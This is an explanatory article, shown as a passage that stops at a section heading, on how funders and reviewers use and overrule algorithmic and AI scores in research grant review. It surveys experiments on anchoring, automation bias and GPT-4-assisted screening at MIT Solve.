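# Human review of algorithmic scores in public research funding

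## How research money is awarded and where a machine score enters

Public research funders rely on researchers to judge which research the public should pay for. Experts read proposals or published papers, rate them and argue about them in panels, and an official then signs the decision. Some funders now also show these people a machine's output. An algorithmic score is a number, class, rank or yes/no flag that a formula or statistical model attaches to a proposal, paper or grant. It may be based on something as simple as a citation count or come from a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Human review of algorithmic scores means that a person sees such an output before the decision and has the power to decide otherwise.

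### Two channels of public money

Public money reaches researchers through two channels, which Larrue, Guellec and Sgard described in a 2018 chapter for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Researchers win project funding in a formal competition, and it pays for a single piece of research limited in scope, budget and time. Block funding goes to a university or institute as a lump sum, usually every year, and the institution decides how to spend it. Project funding typically makes up between a quarter and a half of the total in the European countries with data.

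Countries award much of their block funding without judging research quality. Most still allocate it mainly on historical grounds, adjusted for factors such as student and staff numbers, but many have added a part that depends on performance. In Norway, research performance affected only 15% of the block grant, according to Larrue and colleagues, while Poland, Portugal and the United Kingdom relied heavily on it.

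Britain uses both channels. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) comprises seven research councils, which award project grants; Research England, which pays block grants to English universities; and Innovate UK, which funds business projects. In 2021–22, by UKRI's figures, the councils awarded English universities £2.3 billion in competitive grants and Research England allocated £2.1 billion. Research England distributes most of its money using a formula that includes the amount and quality of research. The quality ratings come from a periodic national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework, last held in 2021 and next due in 2029.

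In block funding, a machine score usually applies to an existing paper that has had some time to gather citations, and one wrong score among thousands has little effect. Project funding decisions use scores of planned research, where a single wrong score can prevent a project from being funded.

### The steps of a competition

Grant competitions vary, but the procedure described in UKRI's *How we make decisions* is fairly typical. Once an application has passed the eligibility check, outside experts each review it against published criteria, normally without comparing it with its rivals. The applicant may respond to their comments. A panel then reads the application, the reviews and the response, agrees a score, and sorts the applications into three tiers. UKRI gives the top tier priority for funding and removes the bottom tier from consideration. It can use strategic considerations or a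 random draw to choose from the middle tier, as far as the budget allows. Where tiers are impractical, the panel ranks all the applications and UKRI funds them in order until the money runs out. In some competitions, a panel does the whole assessment without written reviews.

UKRI's policy on assessment assigns the funding decision to staff outside the panel, who have delegated authority and must act independently of the assessors. The Croatian Science Foundation divides the work similarly. Its panels draw up the ranking and its management board decides after financial negotiations, according to Srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*. UKRI's policy does not cover "funding decisions made through algorithms", a phrase it does not define. The separation of duties therefore applies when a panel reads a machine score, but on the policy's wording it would not apply if an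 algorithm made the decision by itself.

A score can enter this sequence at four points.

| Point of entry | What the score does | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | Flags proposals as ineligible, as near-copies of others or as unlikely to succeed, and may remove them | Funder staff, or experts whom the funder asks to check the flagged proposals |
| Beside the reviewer | Appears next to the proposal while an expert rates it | The reviewer, and later the panel |
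| In the panel's ranking | Orders the proposals or marks those near the funding line | The panel, and then the official or board that signs |
| After the award | Flags running grants, for example for missing reports | Grant officers and their superiors |

Overruling a machine score is easier at some of the four stages than at others. Before review, nobody has read the proposal, so a person who wants to return a flagged proposal to the competition must first read it and find a reason. A reviewer can overrule a score by writing down a different number, which takes no effort and may leave no trace. A panel member has to persuade colleagues. After the award, the grant officer decides about money that a research team is already spending. Whether an official's signature legally counts as human review is a separate question.

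Most current uses of algorithms come early in the funding process. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook written with 13 funders for the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), lists matching reviewers to proposals, checking similarity and eligibility, and quality control of the reviews themselves. It suggests that legitimate use might still be limited to the administrative work traditionally done by staff, with peers judging content. Its own cautions show that this limit is blurry. Reviewer matching seems administrative, but it changes who judges a proposal and therefore its chances. The handbook also warns that a model trained on past awards will probably work poorly for radically new ideas, which is a reason to give a person the power to overrule it.

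### What a reviewer does with a score

Suppose a reviewer rates a proposal 4 on a scale of 1 to 10, then sees a machine score of 7 and changes her rating to 5. How to describe the change depends on why she made it and how reliable the machine score was.

If a machine score of 7 reflected something real that a reviewer had missed, she learned from it when she moved her own score towards it. Anchoring is a shift towards a number that someone has seen, beyond what the information in that number justifies. If the 7 justified a shift of half a point and she moved a whole point, half of her shift was anchoring.

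*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) divides automation bias into two classes of error, which psychologists call commission and omission: a person follows a wrong output, or stops looking because the machine raised no alarm. Our reviewer commits the first if the proposal really deserved a 4, and would commit the second if she stopped checking budgets because the software had flagged none. The paper contrasts both with algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting a machine's advice even when evidence shows it is more accurate than people. It also reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance, while social accountability reduces it. Grant review is complex and often hurried. UKRI keeps its reviewers anonymous to applicants but publishes the names of its panellists, so one might expect more automation bias in written reviews than in panels, although this extrapolates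 from other kinds of work.

Deference means accepting a recommendation in place of one's own judgement. If the reviewer had changed her 4 to a 7 because the machine's score was 7, she would have deferred, which might have been sensible if the proposal lay far outside her field. Deference may be rarer than critics fear. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed public officials who work with algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement. Aversion was the next most common response, and deference was rare. Interviews could understate deference, however, because people may not notice how a score affects them or may not want to admit it.

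*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* uses the term "selective adherence" for people adopting algorithmic advice when it matches stereotypes. The term also fits the milder case in which people follow advice that agrees with what they already thought. Selective adherence only shows over many cases. A reviewer adheres selectively if she moves towards the machine's score of 7 when the applicant works at a famous university but ignores the same score when the applicant works at an obscure one.

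An override is a human decision that goes against the machine's recommendation. If the funding line is 6, the machine's 7 is a recommendation to fund and the reviewer's 5 is a recommendation to reject. She has therefore overridden the machine, even though she moved her rating one point towards its score. A funder that counts only overrides would record her as independent and miss that shift.

### Measuring the shift

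Researchers measure such shifts with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (advice − first rating)

For our reviewer, the weight is (5 − 4) / (7 − 4) = 1/3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, 1 that she adopted it, and a negative value that she moved away from it. The formula is undefined when the score equals the first rating, and it can't be used without a recorded first rating. A funder that shows the score from the start doesn't collect that rating, so it can only compare reviewers who saw a score with reviewers who did not.

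The weight of advice does not tell us whether 1/3 was too much. Suppose that both the reviewer and the machine estimate the proposal's true quality, each with an independent error and no systematic slant. The best combined estimate then gives the machine a weight of

V(reviewer) / (V(reviewer) + V(machine))

where V is the variance of each one's error. If the machine's error variance is twice the reviewer's, the right weight is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 and her move to 5 was exactly right. If the machine's number is pure noise, the right weight is close to zero and nearly all of the same move was anchoring. The ratings look identical in the two cases.

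Good proposals tend to get both high machine scores and high human ratings, so observing more reviewers does not show whether the score influenced them. A reviewer may also raise her rating on a second reading for reasons unrelated to the score. To isolate the score's effect, an experimenter has to alter the displayed score at random, so that some reviewers see a 7 and others a 5 for the same proposal. The two-point difference contains no information about the proposal. If the reviewers who saw a 7 give final ratings that average half a point higher, the displayed score caused that difference, and nothing in the proposal justified it.

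A reviewer who trusts the machine has the same good reason to follow an altered score as to follow a genuine one. The experimenter can call her response a mistake of judgement only if the experimenter had told her how little the score was worth, or knows how accurate genuine scores are and compares the weight she gave the score with the weight that accuracy justifies.

### The missing answer key

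The accuracy of scores in grant review is hard to determine. When a radiologist and a machine disagree about a scan, a biopsy can often show which was right, but no comparable test exists for a research proposal. The usual substitutes, agreement among experts and the later success of the project, are poor measures of a score's accuracy.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed agreement using 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications from four Norwegian funders. A standard measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between applications rather than from reviewers or circumstances. By convention, 0.75 counts as good. The four funders' average values were between 0.50 and 0.65. For a single reviewer, earlier studies cited in the paper found 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation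 and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). At r = 0.26, three reviewers reach about 0.51, and nine are needed to pass 0.75.

Reviewers agree more at some funders. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found generally very high agreement among the experts who assessed applications for these EU research grants, and attributes it in part to the high quality of the submissions. Disagreement is not always a fault, since experts with different knowledge ought to notice different things. But where individual ratings are unreliable, one reviewer's disagreement with a machine score is weak evidence that the machine was wrong, because another reviewer might have disagreed in the other direction.

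A project's success takes years to show and can be observed only if the project was funded. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* could follow only 227 projects from 2,063 applications, because the other 1,836 produced no funded project. Suppose a panel rescues a proposal that the machine had flagged, and the project goes well. The panel may have corrected the machine, but the proposal that lost its place might have done even better, and there is no way to find out. Hesselberg and colleagues also quote a literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance", so the panel's verdict cannot be treated as the correct answer either.

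A funder can run the algorithm on live applications without letting its output affect any decision. This parallel run shows how often the algorithm and the panel differ, but not which is right.

### Two errors and a rising pile

Pre-screening, the removal of proposals before full expert review, can lead to two kinds of error. It can remove a proposal that full review would have funded (a false rejection), or it can pass a proposal that had no chance of being funded and so waste experts' time (a wasted review). A stricter screen reduces wasted reviews but increases false rejections. Funders see wasted reviews in reviewers' hours and late decisions, but they cannot detect false rejections unless someone reviews the discarded proposals anyway.

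Accuracy figures can obscure how many good projects a screen loses. If full review would fund 50 of 1,000 applications, and a screen removes 300, including 3 of those 50, the screen is right about 99% of the proposals it removes but loses 6% of the projects worth funding. A high percentage is easy to reach here, since removing 300 proposals by lottery would on average be right 95% of the time while losing 15 of the 50.

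Reviewers agree more often on weak proposals than on strong ones. Using a hypothetical funding threshold, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed about fundability for 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of the gap arises because the threshold placed most of the scale in the unfundable range. The result favours screening out weak applications but gives little support to ranking the strongest ones by machine.

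Funders are considering such tools because applications are increasing. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025, with increases ranging from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of researcher-led science, received 7,710 proposals for its early-career Starting Grants in the call that closed in October 2026, 60.4% more than the year before. About one in 20 is expected to succeed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*. The success rate in the previous round was 8.8%, according to EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026*.

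It is unclear how much of this is due to applicants writing with AI, because the ERC had also just widened eligibility from two to seven years after the doctorate to anything up to ten. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who carried out the RoRI analysis, suspect that AI played a significant part, but say in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" the link. The change in the effort involved is easier to see. At Innovate UK, four in five applicants now use generative AI to prepare their bids, and Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System* observes that a plausible application now takes much less effort to produce but no less to assess.

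Rees and Wilsdon want funders to use AI for shortlisting, while taking care not to concentrate money further on those who already have it. UKRI, which aims to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, is moving more slowly. It will test having its own staff reject some applications early, and will begin its work with AI by comparing a system's conclusions about past applications with the decisions actually made.

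How much a screen can safely remove depends on how many applications are weak, and accounts of this conflict. Times Higher Education, citing the RoRI analysis, reports that the share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. On those figures, a screen that discarded the lowest fifth would have removed mostly hopeless bids in 2018, if it worked perfectly. In 2025, at least three-quarters of the applications it discarded would have been good enough for further consideration. But Mari Moora, a former ERC panel member, told ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* that average scientific quality had not risen with the number of applications, and that the proposals she took to be largely machine-written were dull and short of original ideas. If her experience is typical, a screen would still have plenty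 to remove.

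## Experiments that show reviewers and officials a score

Few researchers have run randomised experiments inside working peer review. Boudreau reviews such trials at journals, conferences and funders in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (revised January 2026), and calls causal research on the subject limited. One of the most informative trials showed invented scores to scientists who were rating real grant proposals, but the scientists believed the scores came from colleagues rather than an algorithm. Much of the evidence on machine advice comes from outside science, from studies of people who judge teachers, families or job applicants.

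### How far reviewers move towards someone else's number

A 2017 competition organised with Harvard Medical School drew 47 proposals, each a short description of a health problem that computational analysis might help to solve. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools, about three-quarters of them from Harvard, to review the proposals, and matched reviewers to proposals by expertise. On average, nine reviewers gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 8, without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

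The next screen showed the reviewer her own scores beside a range, such as 2–5, that the experimenters had invented and attributed to other reviewers. If her own score was between 3 and 6, they chose at random whether the range would lie above or below it. At the ends of the scale only one direction was possible. They also randomly described the other reviewers either as scientists in her own line of work or as data scientists. She could then revise her score. A small control group could also revise their scores, but saw only their own. The organisers made the 12 awards, of $500 or $1,000 each, on the initial scores alone, so the invented ranges could not affect who won.

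Reviewers revised their score in 47.1% of the 393 reviews in which they saw an invented range of scores from other reviewers, and in none of the 30 control reviews. All but one of the revisions moved towards the invented scores, and nearly nine in ten were by a single point. The supposed discipline of the other reviewers made no difference.

Reviewers who saw a range changed their scores by about half a point on average, counting those who did not move. A later account, *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021), puts the range two to three points from the reviewer's own score, so the average weight of advice, or the share of that distance moved, was roughly a fifth. If the scores had been genuine and had come from k colleagues, each as reliable as the reviewer and with independent errors, the variance of their average would have been 1/k of hers, and the best weight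 for that average would have been k/(k + 1). Two such colleagues would have justified moving two-thirds of the way. By this standard the reviewers moved too little, and Teplitskiy and colleagues also attribute the result to the familiar tendency to overvalue one's own opinion. The shift is therefore poor evidence of anchoring, since reviewers had good reason to treat the scores they saw as information. In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, Teplitskiy said that taking the opinions of serious experts into account is generally a good thing.

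Small revisions can still change which proposals get funded. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that only two of six winning proposals would have stayed winners on the revised scores. The leading proposals must have been very close together, because the averages can hardly have moved much. If about half of nine reviewers change their scores by one point, in more or less random directions, most of the changes cancel and the average typically shifts by about a quarter of a point.

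All nine reviewers would see the same machine score, so its effects would not cancel in this way, and any error in it would pull all their scores in the same direction. If they were as willing to revise as the reviewers in the experiment, a machine score well below their own would lower their average by nearly half a point. This assumes that reviewers treat a machine much as they treat colleagues, which the experiment did not test.

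The most highly cited 10% of reviewers revised their scores 24 percentage points less often than the rest. Men revised 12.5 percentage points less often than women, after adjustment for rank, confidence, self-reported expertise and other factors. This gap disappeared in subfields where about 60% of the reviewers were women. Women's initial scores were about as far from their colleagues' scores as men's were, so women did not have more to correct. These are associations, since researchers cannot randomise gender or fame, but they suggest that eminent men would change their scores least after being shown another score.

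Reviewers who had given very low scores revised upwards in 24% of cases, whereas those who had given very high scores revised downwards in 64%. The two groups may differ in other ways, which weakens the comparison. Among reviewers in the middle, for whom the direction was random, the two rates were almost equal, at 50.0% and 47.9%.

Lane and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with more at stake. This time, 92 reviewers scored 50 proposals about microbes in the human body, which were competing for five awards of up to $50,000. The invented range was now 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 on a nine-point scale, regardless of the reviewer's own score. Across both experiments, reviewers lowered their scores by an average of 0.73 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by an average of 0.46 after seeing higher ones.

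Most of that asymmetry disappears among reviewers whose initial scores were in the middle of the scale, where they could be shown either higher or lower scores. Compared with reviewers who saw a range that included their own score, these reviewers lowered their scores by 0.63 after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. The gap widens again, to 0.66 against 0.50, when Lane and colleagues compare reviewers who started from the same score, and widens further when they compare the same reviewer across several proposals. Criticism probably does influence reviewers more than praise, but the size of the difference depends on the comparison used. If the same holds for machine scores, an algorithm that errs equally often in both directions will hurt more proposals than it helps.

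The second experiment also asked reviewers to explain their scores. One reviewer had given a proposal 5 and lowered it to 3 after seeing an invented range of 1–3. This reviewer wrote that the applicants had not explained how they would control for a factor that strongly affects gut bacteria, and that the clinical impact would be minimal. The invented lower scores had led reviewers to look for faults, and they found some. Lane and colleagues classed 84.6% of the comments made after reviewers saw lower scores as about the proposal's merits, compared with 73.9% after they saw higher ones.

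Those faults may well have been real, but a funder who read the comment would see a reasoned scientific objection and would not know that a score had prompted it. Written reasons are therefore weak evidence that a reviewer judged independently of a score.

### When the number is one's own

Reviewers might be slow to revise a score simply because they have already committed to it. This is also anchoring, with their own first score as the anchor. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested for it in 108 computer scientists, nearly all doctoral students, who each reviewed the same fake paper during a half-hour video call.

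The paper presented its main result as an animated graph. The graph worked properly for half the participants, and its last frame showed the paper's measure of success rising from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale.

The other half saw a graph that had frozen on its first frame, where the improvement was only 0.02. After they submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise. They had no reason to punish the paper's authors for the fault. If their first scores influenced their revisions, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the people who saw the working graph from the start.

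Liu and colleagues found no significant sign of this. The average overall score, on a ten-point scale, rose from 5.52 before the correction to 5.91 after it. The comparison group averaged 6.04, so the revisions closed three-quarters of the gap. They closed the whole gap on a separate score for the paper's evidence, which the frozen graph affected most directly. Only 15 of the 54 participants who could revise changed their overall score, so a low rate of revision does not by itself prove stubbornness.

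The experiment was too small to settle whether reviewers anchor on their initial scores. It measured the probability that a randomly chosen member of the comparison group gave a higher score than a randomly chosen reviser, with ties split evenly, so 0.5 means no difference. For the overall score, this probability was 0.59 before any correction and 0.50 afterward (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.61). Because the interval includes 0.59, complete anchoring, in which reviewers stay at their initial scores, remains possible. For the evidence score, the probability was 0.64 before the correction, which is outside the later interval of 0.38 to 0.59. This is evidence against complete anchoring on that score, but a partial effect remains possible.

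Liu's participants received evidence, in the form of a better graph that anyone could read, and the comparison group provided a standard for how far they should revise their ratings. Teplitskiy's reviewers received only numbers, without reasons, and there was no such standard. A machine score shown without reasons resembles what Teplitskiy's reviewers received. Liu's experiment is more relevant to a funder that collects a reviewer's own rating before revealing the machine's, and it offers some mild reassurance that people still respond to evidence after recording a rating. Reviewers also do not always follow their colleagues' opinions. Liu and colleagues mention a randomised trial at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, that looked for herding in reviewers' discussions and found none.

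### Whether people follow a machine more than an expert

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. None of the three experiments found automation bias, which would have made participants more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

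Participants may still have trusted both the algorithm and the human advice too much. A grant panel could likewise defer to a machine no more than to a colleague and still defer too much. The result is nonetheless useful for the question of grant review, because if people treat the two kinds of advice alike, the invented colleagues in the medical-school experiment become a more reasonable stand-in for a machine.

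The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants showed selective adherence: they followed a prediction of low performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The timing makes it hard to tell whether officials are more careful than the public or whether these officials were on their guard that year.

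*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites less comforting evidence from real decisions by American judges, who see a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial. Judges overrode scores of low and moderate risk more often when the defendant was black, which helped widen the racial gap in detention after the scores came into use.

### Noticing that a score is wrong

Researchers chose what people saw in all these experiments, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault determined what staff saw while they made real decisions. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has used public records to estimate for them how likely each child is to be the subject of another call or to be placed outside the home. It converts each probability into a score from 1 to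 20 and shows the highest score of any child in the case. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker who wants to close the case needs a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so the tool had computed some scores from incomplete histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct, but some errors were large enough to put a case on the wrong side of the mandatory line.

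The workers' decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so they were using it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is probably because they had heard the call and could look up the administrative records from which the tool should have drawn its inputs. The researchers found no significant effect of the tool on racial or socio-economic disparities.

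This is the most encouraging result for human review among these studies, because ordinary staff working under ordinary conditions caught at least some of the model's mistakes. However, the fault did not affect cases at random, so the affected cases may have differed from the rest in ways that also influenced the workers. The study also counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the model should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and the study does not show that workers noticed such cases.

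A grant reviewer who opens the file can see if a machine has attributed another scientist's papers to the applicant or missed a page of the budget. But if the machine reads everything correctly and undervalues an unusual idea, nothing in the file will show the error, and the reviewer can check the score only against her own judgement.

People may also notice some mistakes more readily than others. De-Arteaga and her co-authors cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

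### Advice added to preference

The largest of these experiments outside the Netherlands deliberately gave professionals discriminatory advice. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran it in 2023 and published the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, in 2025. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by the same team (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), describes the experiment's design.

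The team first had 528 people in Italy and Germany perform two tasks: adding up as many sums as they could in five minutes, and deciding how much of an invested loan to repay to the lender. The team then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out. Leaving them out lowered accuracy from about 91–92% to 84.5%, although the team had no separate test data and warns that such figures may overstate the models' accuracy.

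Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, as if hiring or lending. 460 decided without advice, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. The team told those who saw grades which model had produced them, and that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually performed.

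Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair model no more than the generic one, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the model's recommendation. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the experiment, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, since overseers are equally likely to follow either kind of advice. That is right, but in this experiment the professionals were about equally reluctant to follow either.

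Although the advice had only a weak influence, it changed who was chosen. Without advice, the professionals somewhat favoured women. They showed no gender preference when advised by the fair model, and discriminated against women when advised by the generic model, which strongly favoured men. The generic model also biased their choices against Italians, and the fair model did not remove the nationality bias.

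Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. This pattern could reflect selective adherence, but it would also appear if the advice influenced everyone equally. Suppose that without advice, one person would choose applicant A 60% of the time and a second person would do so 40% of the time. If the machine recommends A and this raises both figures by five points, the first person will agree with the machine 65% of the time and the second 45%.

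The experiment could distinguish between these explanations because it included a group that received no advice. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much whether they saw advice from the fair model, the generic model or neither. They seem to have added the advice to their existing leanings. A funder whose records show more overrides for one kind of applicant could tell which explanation applied only if some reviewers rated comparable proposals without seeing the score.

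Thirteen of the professionals later joined interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer's views and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the machine's had turned out well, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the machine. A reviewer who sees her role the same way will look to the funder's instructions for how much weight to give the score.

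### From these tasks to grant review

The studies differ in whether anything real depended on the decision, and in what the researchers could use as a standard of correctness.

| Study | Who decided | What they saw | Real consequences | Standard of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Medical-school faculty | Invented scores from supposed colleagues | Real awards, but based on the initial scores | None |
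| Liu and colleagues | Computer scientists, mostly doctoral students | A corrected graph, after scoring a flawed one | None | Scores from people who saw the correct graph first |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Participants in the Netherlands; civil servants in the third experiment | A prediction about a teacher, from an algorithm or an expert | None | Other evidence that contradicted the prediction |
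| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | Child-welfare hotline staff | Risk scores, some miscalculated | Investigations of families | The correctly calculated score |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Human-resources and banking professionals | Grades from a fair or a discriminatory model | Small payments | The applicants' actual performance |

The kind of task probably matters a lot. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* points out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, such as in a cockpit or clinic, where there is a fact to find, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even a good prediction will often fail. Grant review involves both kinds of task. Reviewers would probably trust software too much when checking facts, such as whether a budget adds up or a proposal copies an earlier one. The professionals who barely followed a profitable recommendation suggest that reviewers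 may trust it too little when forecasting whether a project will lead anywhere. This is a guess from other fields, but it implies that a funder should not expect the same problem at every stage of a competition.

The stakes are harder to compare. Only the hotline staff made decisions with serious consequences, and they worked under supervisors. A research team can lose several years of funding because of a wrong decision in grant review, but the reviewer is seldom affected and seldom hears about it. Workloads also differ. In the medical-school experiment, 72% of the reviewers read only one proposal, which gave them more opportunity to form their own view than a panel member has with many applications and a deadline.

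Expertise seems to make reviewers less likely to be swayed by a score they are shown, but the evidence is thin. The most cited reviewers changed their scores least, but citations reflect standing as well as knowledge, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found almost no relation between a reviewer's citation record and how closely their scores agreed with other reviewers' scores. In the paper-review experiment, participants who lacked confidence showed a hint of anchoring, but there were only 13 of them in each group. Funders often have to send interdisciplinary proposals to people who know only part of the subject, and neither experiment provides much evidence about how such reviewers would respond to a machine's score.

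Experiments on grant review can establish only a limited amount because they have no correct answers to check decisions against. Gaudeul's team knew how the applicants had done on their sums, so it could say that the professionals would have done better to follow the machine. Teplitskiy and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of a review's quality. They could show that the invented scores changed ratings, but not whether genuine scores would have improved them. A funder that randomised a machine score among its reviewers would have the same problem unless it also funded some of the proposals that the machine or the reviewers wanted to reject. The randomised trial at MIT Solve, in which screeners saw advice from the language model GPT-4, is closer to the funder's situation in one respect, because the advice really came from a machine.

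## The MIT Solve experiment with AI recommendations

MIT Solve, an organisation within the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for technology-based social ventures. It is not a public funder, and it does not fund research. Its 2024 trial used GPT-4, which newer models overtook long ago, so the quality of the advice is a poor guide to what a funder would get today. The trial is more useful as evidence of how people treat such advice when they screen large numbers of applications.

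Lane, Boussioux and colleagues first reported the experiment in 2024, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. Jacqueline Lane had also led the second of the experiments with invented scores. Two of the eight authors worked for MIT Solve, which wanted help because the number of applications had grown beyond what its staff could handle.

### Two and a half minutes per entry

MIT Solve received over 2,200 applications in 2024. Its staff normally reject about half of them before outside judges see any. They check whether each application is complete and intelligible, has at least a prototype, addresses the challenge, depends on technology, and is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. They reject any application that fails even one of these five criteria. Two people normally screen each application separately and meet only if they disagree.

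The researchers drew 48 entries at random from the 531 submitted to a challenge on health equity. They gave GPT-4 each entry five times, once for each criterion, along with one entry from the previous year that had passed and one that had failed. The model wrote out its reasoning and then estimated, as a percentage, how likely the entry was to meet the criterion. The researchers set the pass mark at 75% on every criterion so that the tool would reject more than half of the entries, as MIT Solve wanted. They concede that the figure was somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 recommended 20 entries and rejected 28.

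The 228 screeners included 72 "experts": 20 MIT Solve staff and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates. They knew the organisation's process but were not necessarily experts in health. The other 156 screeners were business undergraduates (113) and members of a leadership programme for students and recent graduates from low-income backgrounds (43). Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendation, a pass-or-fail recommendation on each criterion, or the same recommendation with a written rationale. An on-screen timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each entry.

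This produced 3,002 decisions, or about 62 per entry. The entries were real, but Lane and colleagues do not report that these decisions determined which entries advanced. Every screener could open an AI-written summary of the entry, so the condition without recommendations was not entirely free of AI.

### How far the advice moved people

Screeners passed 68% of entries without a recommendation, 62% with a recommendation alone and 57% with a recommendation and a rationale. Screeners in the two AI conditions combined were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without advice. GPT-4's advice to pass made screeners more lenient, and its advice to fail made them harsher. The second effect outweighed the first because the researchers had set the tool to reject most entries, so the result does not mean that AI makes people stricter in general. A lower pass mark might have produced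 the opposite result.

The table shows the share of decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation. In the "no advice" column, people had not seen the recommendation, so any agreement was independent of it. "Objective" covers the criteria on prototype, challenge and technology, and "subjective" covers the other two.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Entries | No advice | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
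|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 11 | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 17 | 24% | 44% | 56% |

GPT-4's advice to pass an entry removed nearly half of the disagreement that existed without it. Advice to reject removed about a third without a rationale and just over two-fifths with one, so by this measure screeners were no more receptive to it. Advice to reject still appears to have had more influence overall, which would fit the stronger effect of low scores in the earlier experiments, but most screeners already agreed with GPT-4 about the entries it passed, so few were left to persuade.

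The written rationale made a difference only when GPT-4 failed an entry on subjective criteria. In those cases, screeners who could read the rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the verdict. The effect remained when Lane and colleagues adjusted for differences between screeners and between entries. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. The 1,018 decisions behind the subjective-criteria result concern only 17 entries, so a few unusually persuasive rationales could account for much of the effect.

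The labels are also open to dispute. Lane and colleagues took them from MIT Solve's staff and regular screeners, who considered the first and last questions subjective. Yet GPT-4's instructions for the first question included checking whether the application was in English and had more than a few words in the required fields. Whether a project "addresses the challenge" was labelled objective, but it seems at least as much a matter of judgement. It is safer to conclude that rationales had their effect where people had mostly disagreed with GPT-4 and had no simple fact to look up.

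The rationale may have had its effect partly by taking up screeners' time. It was about 200 words long, and screeners spent no longer on an entry when they had one, so any time they spent reading it left less for the application. A grant reviewer with an afternoon for each proposal would not face the same trade-off, but a funder's staff sorting hundreds of bids might.

### Experts and close readers

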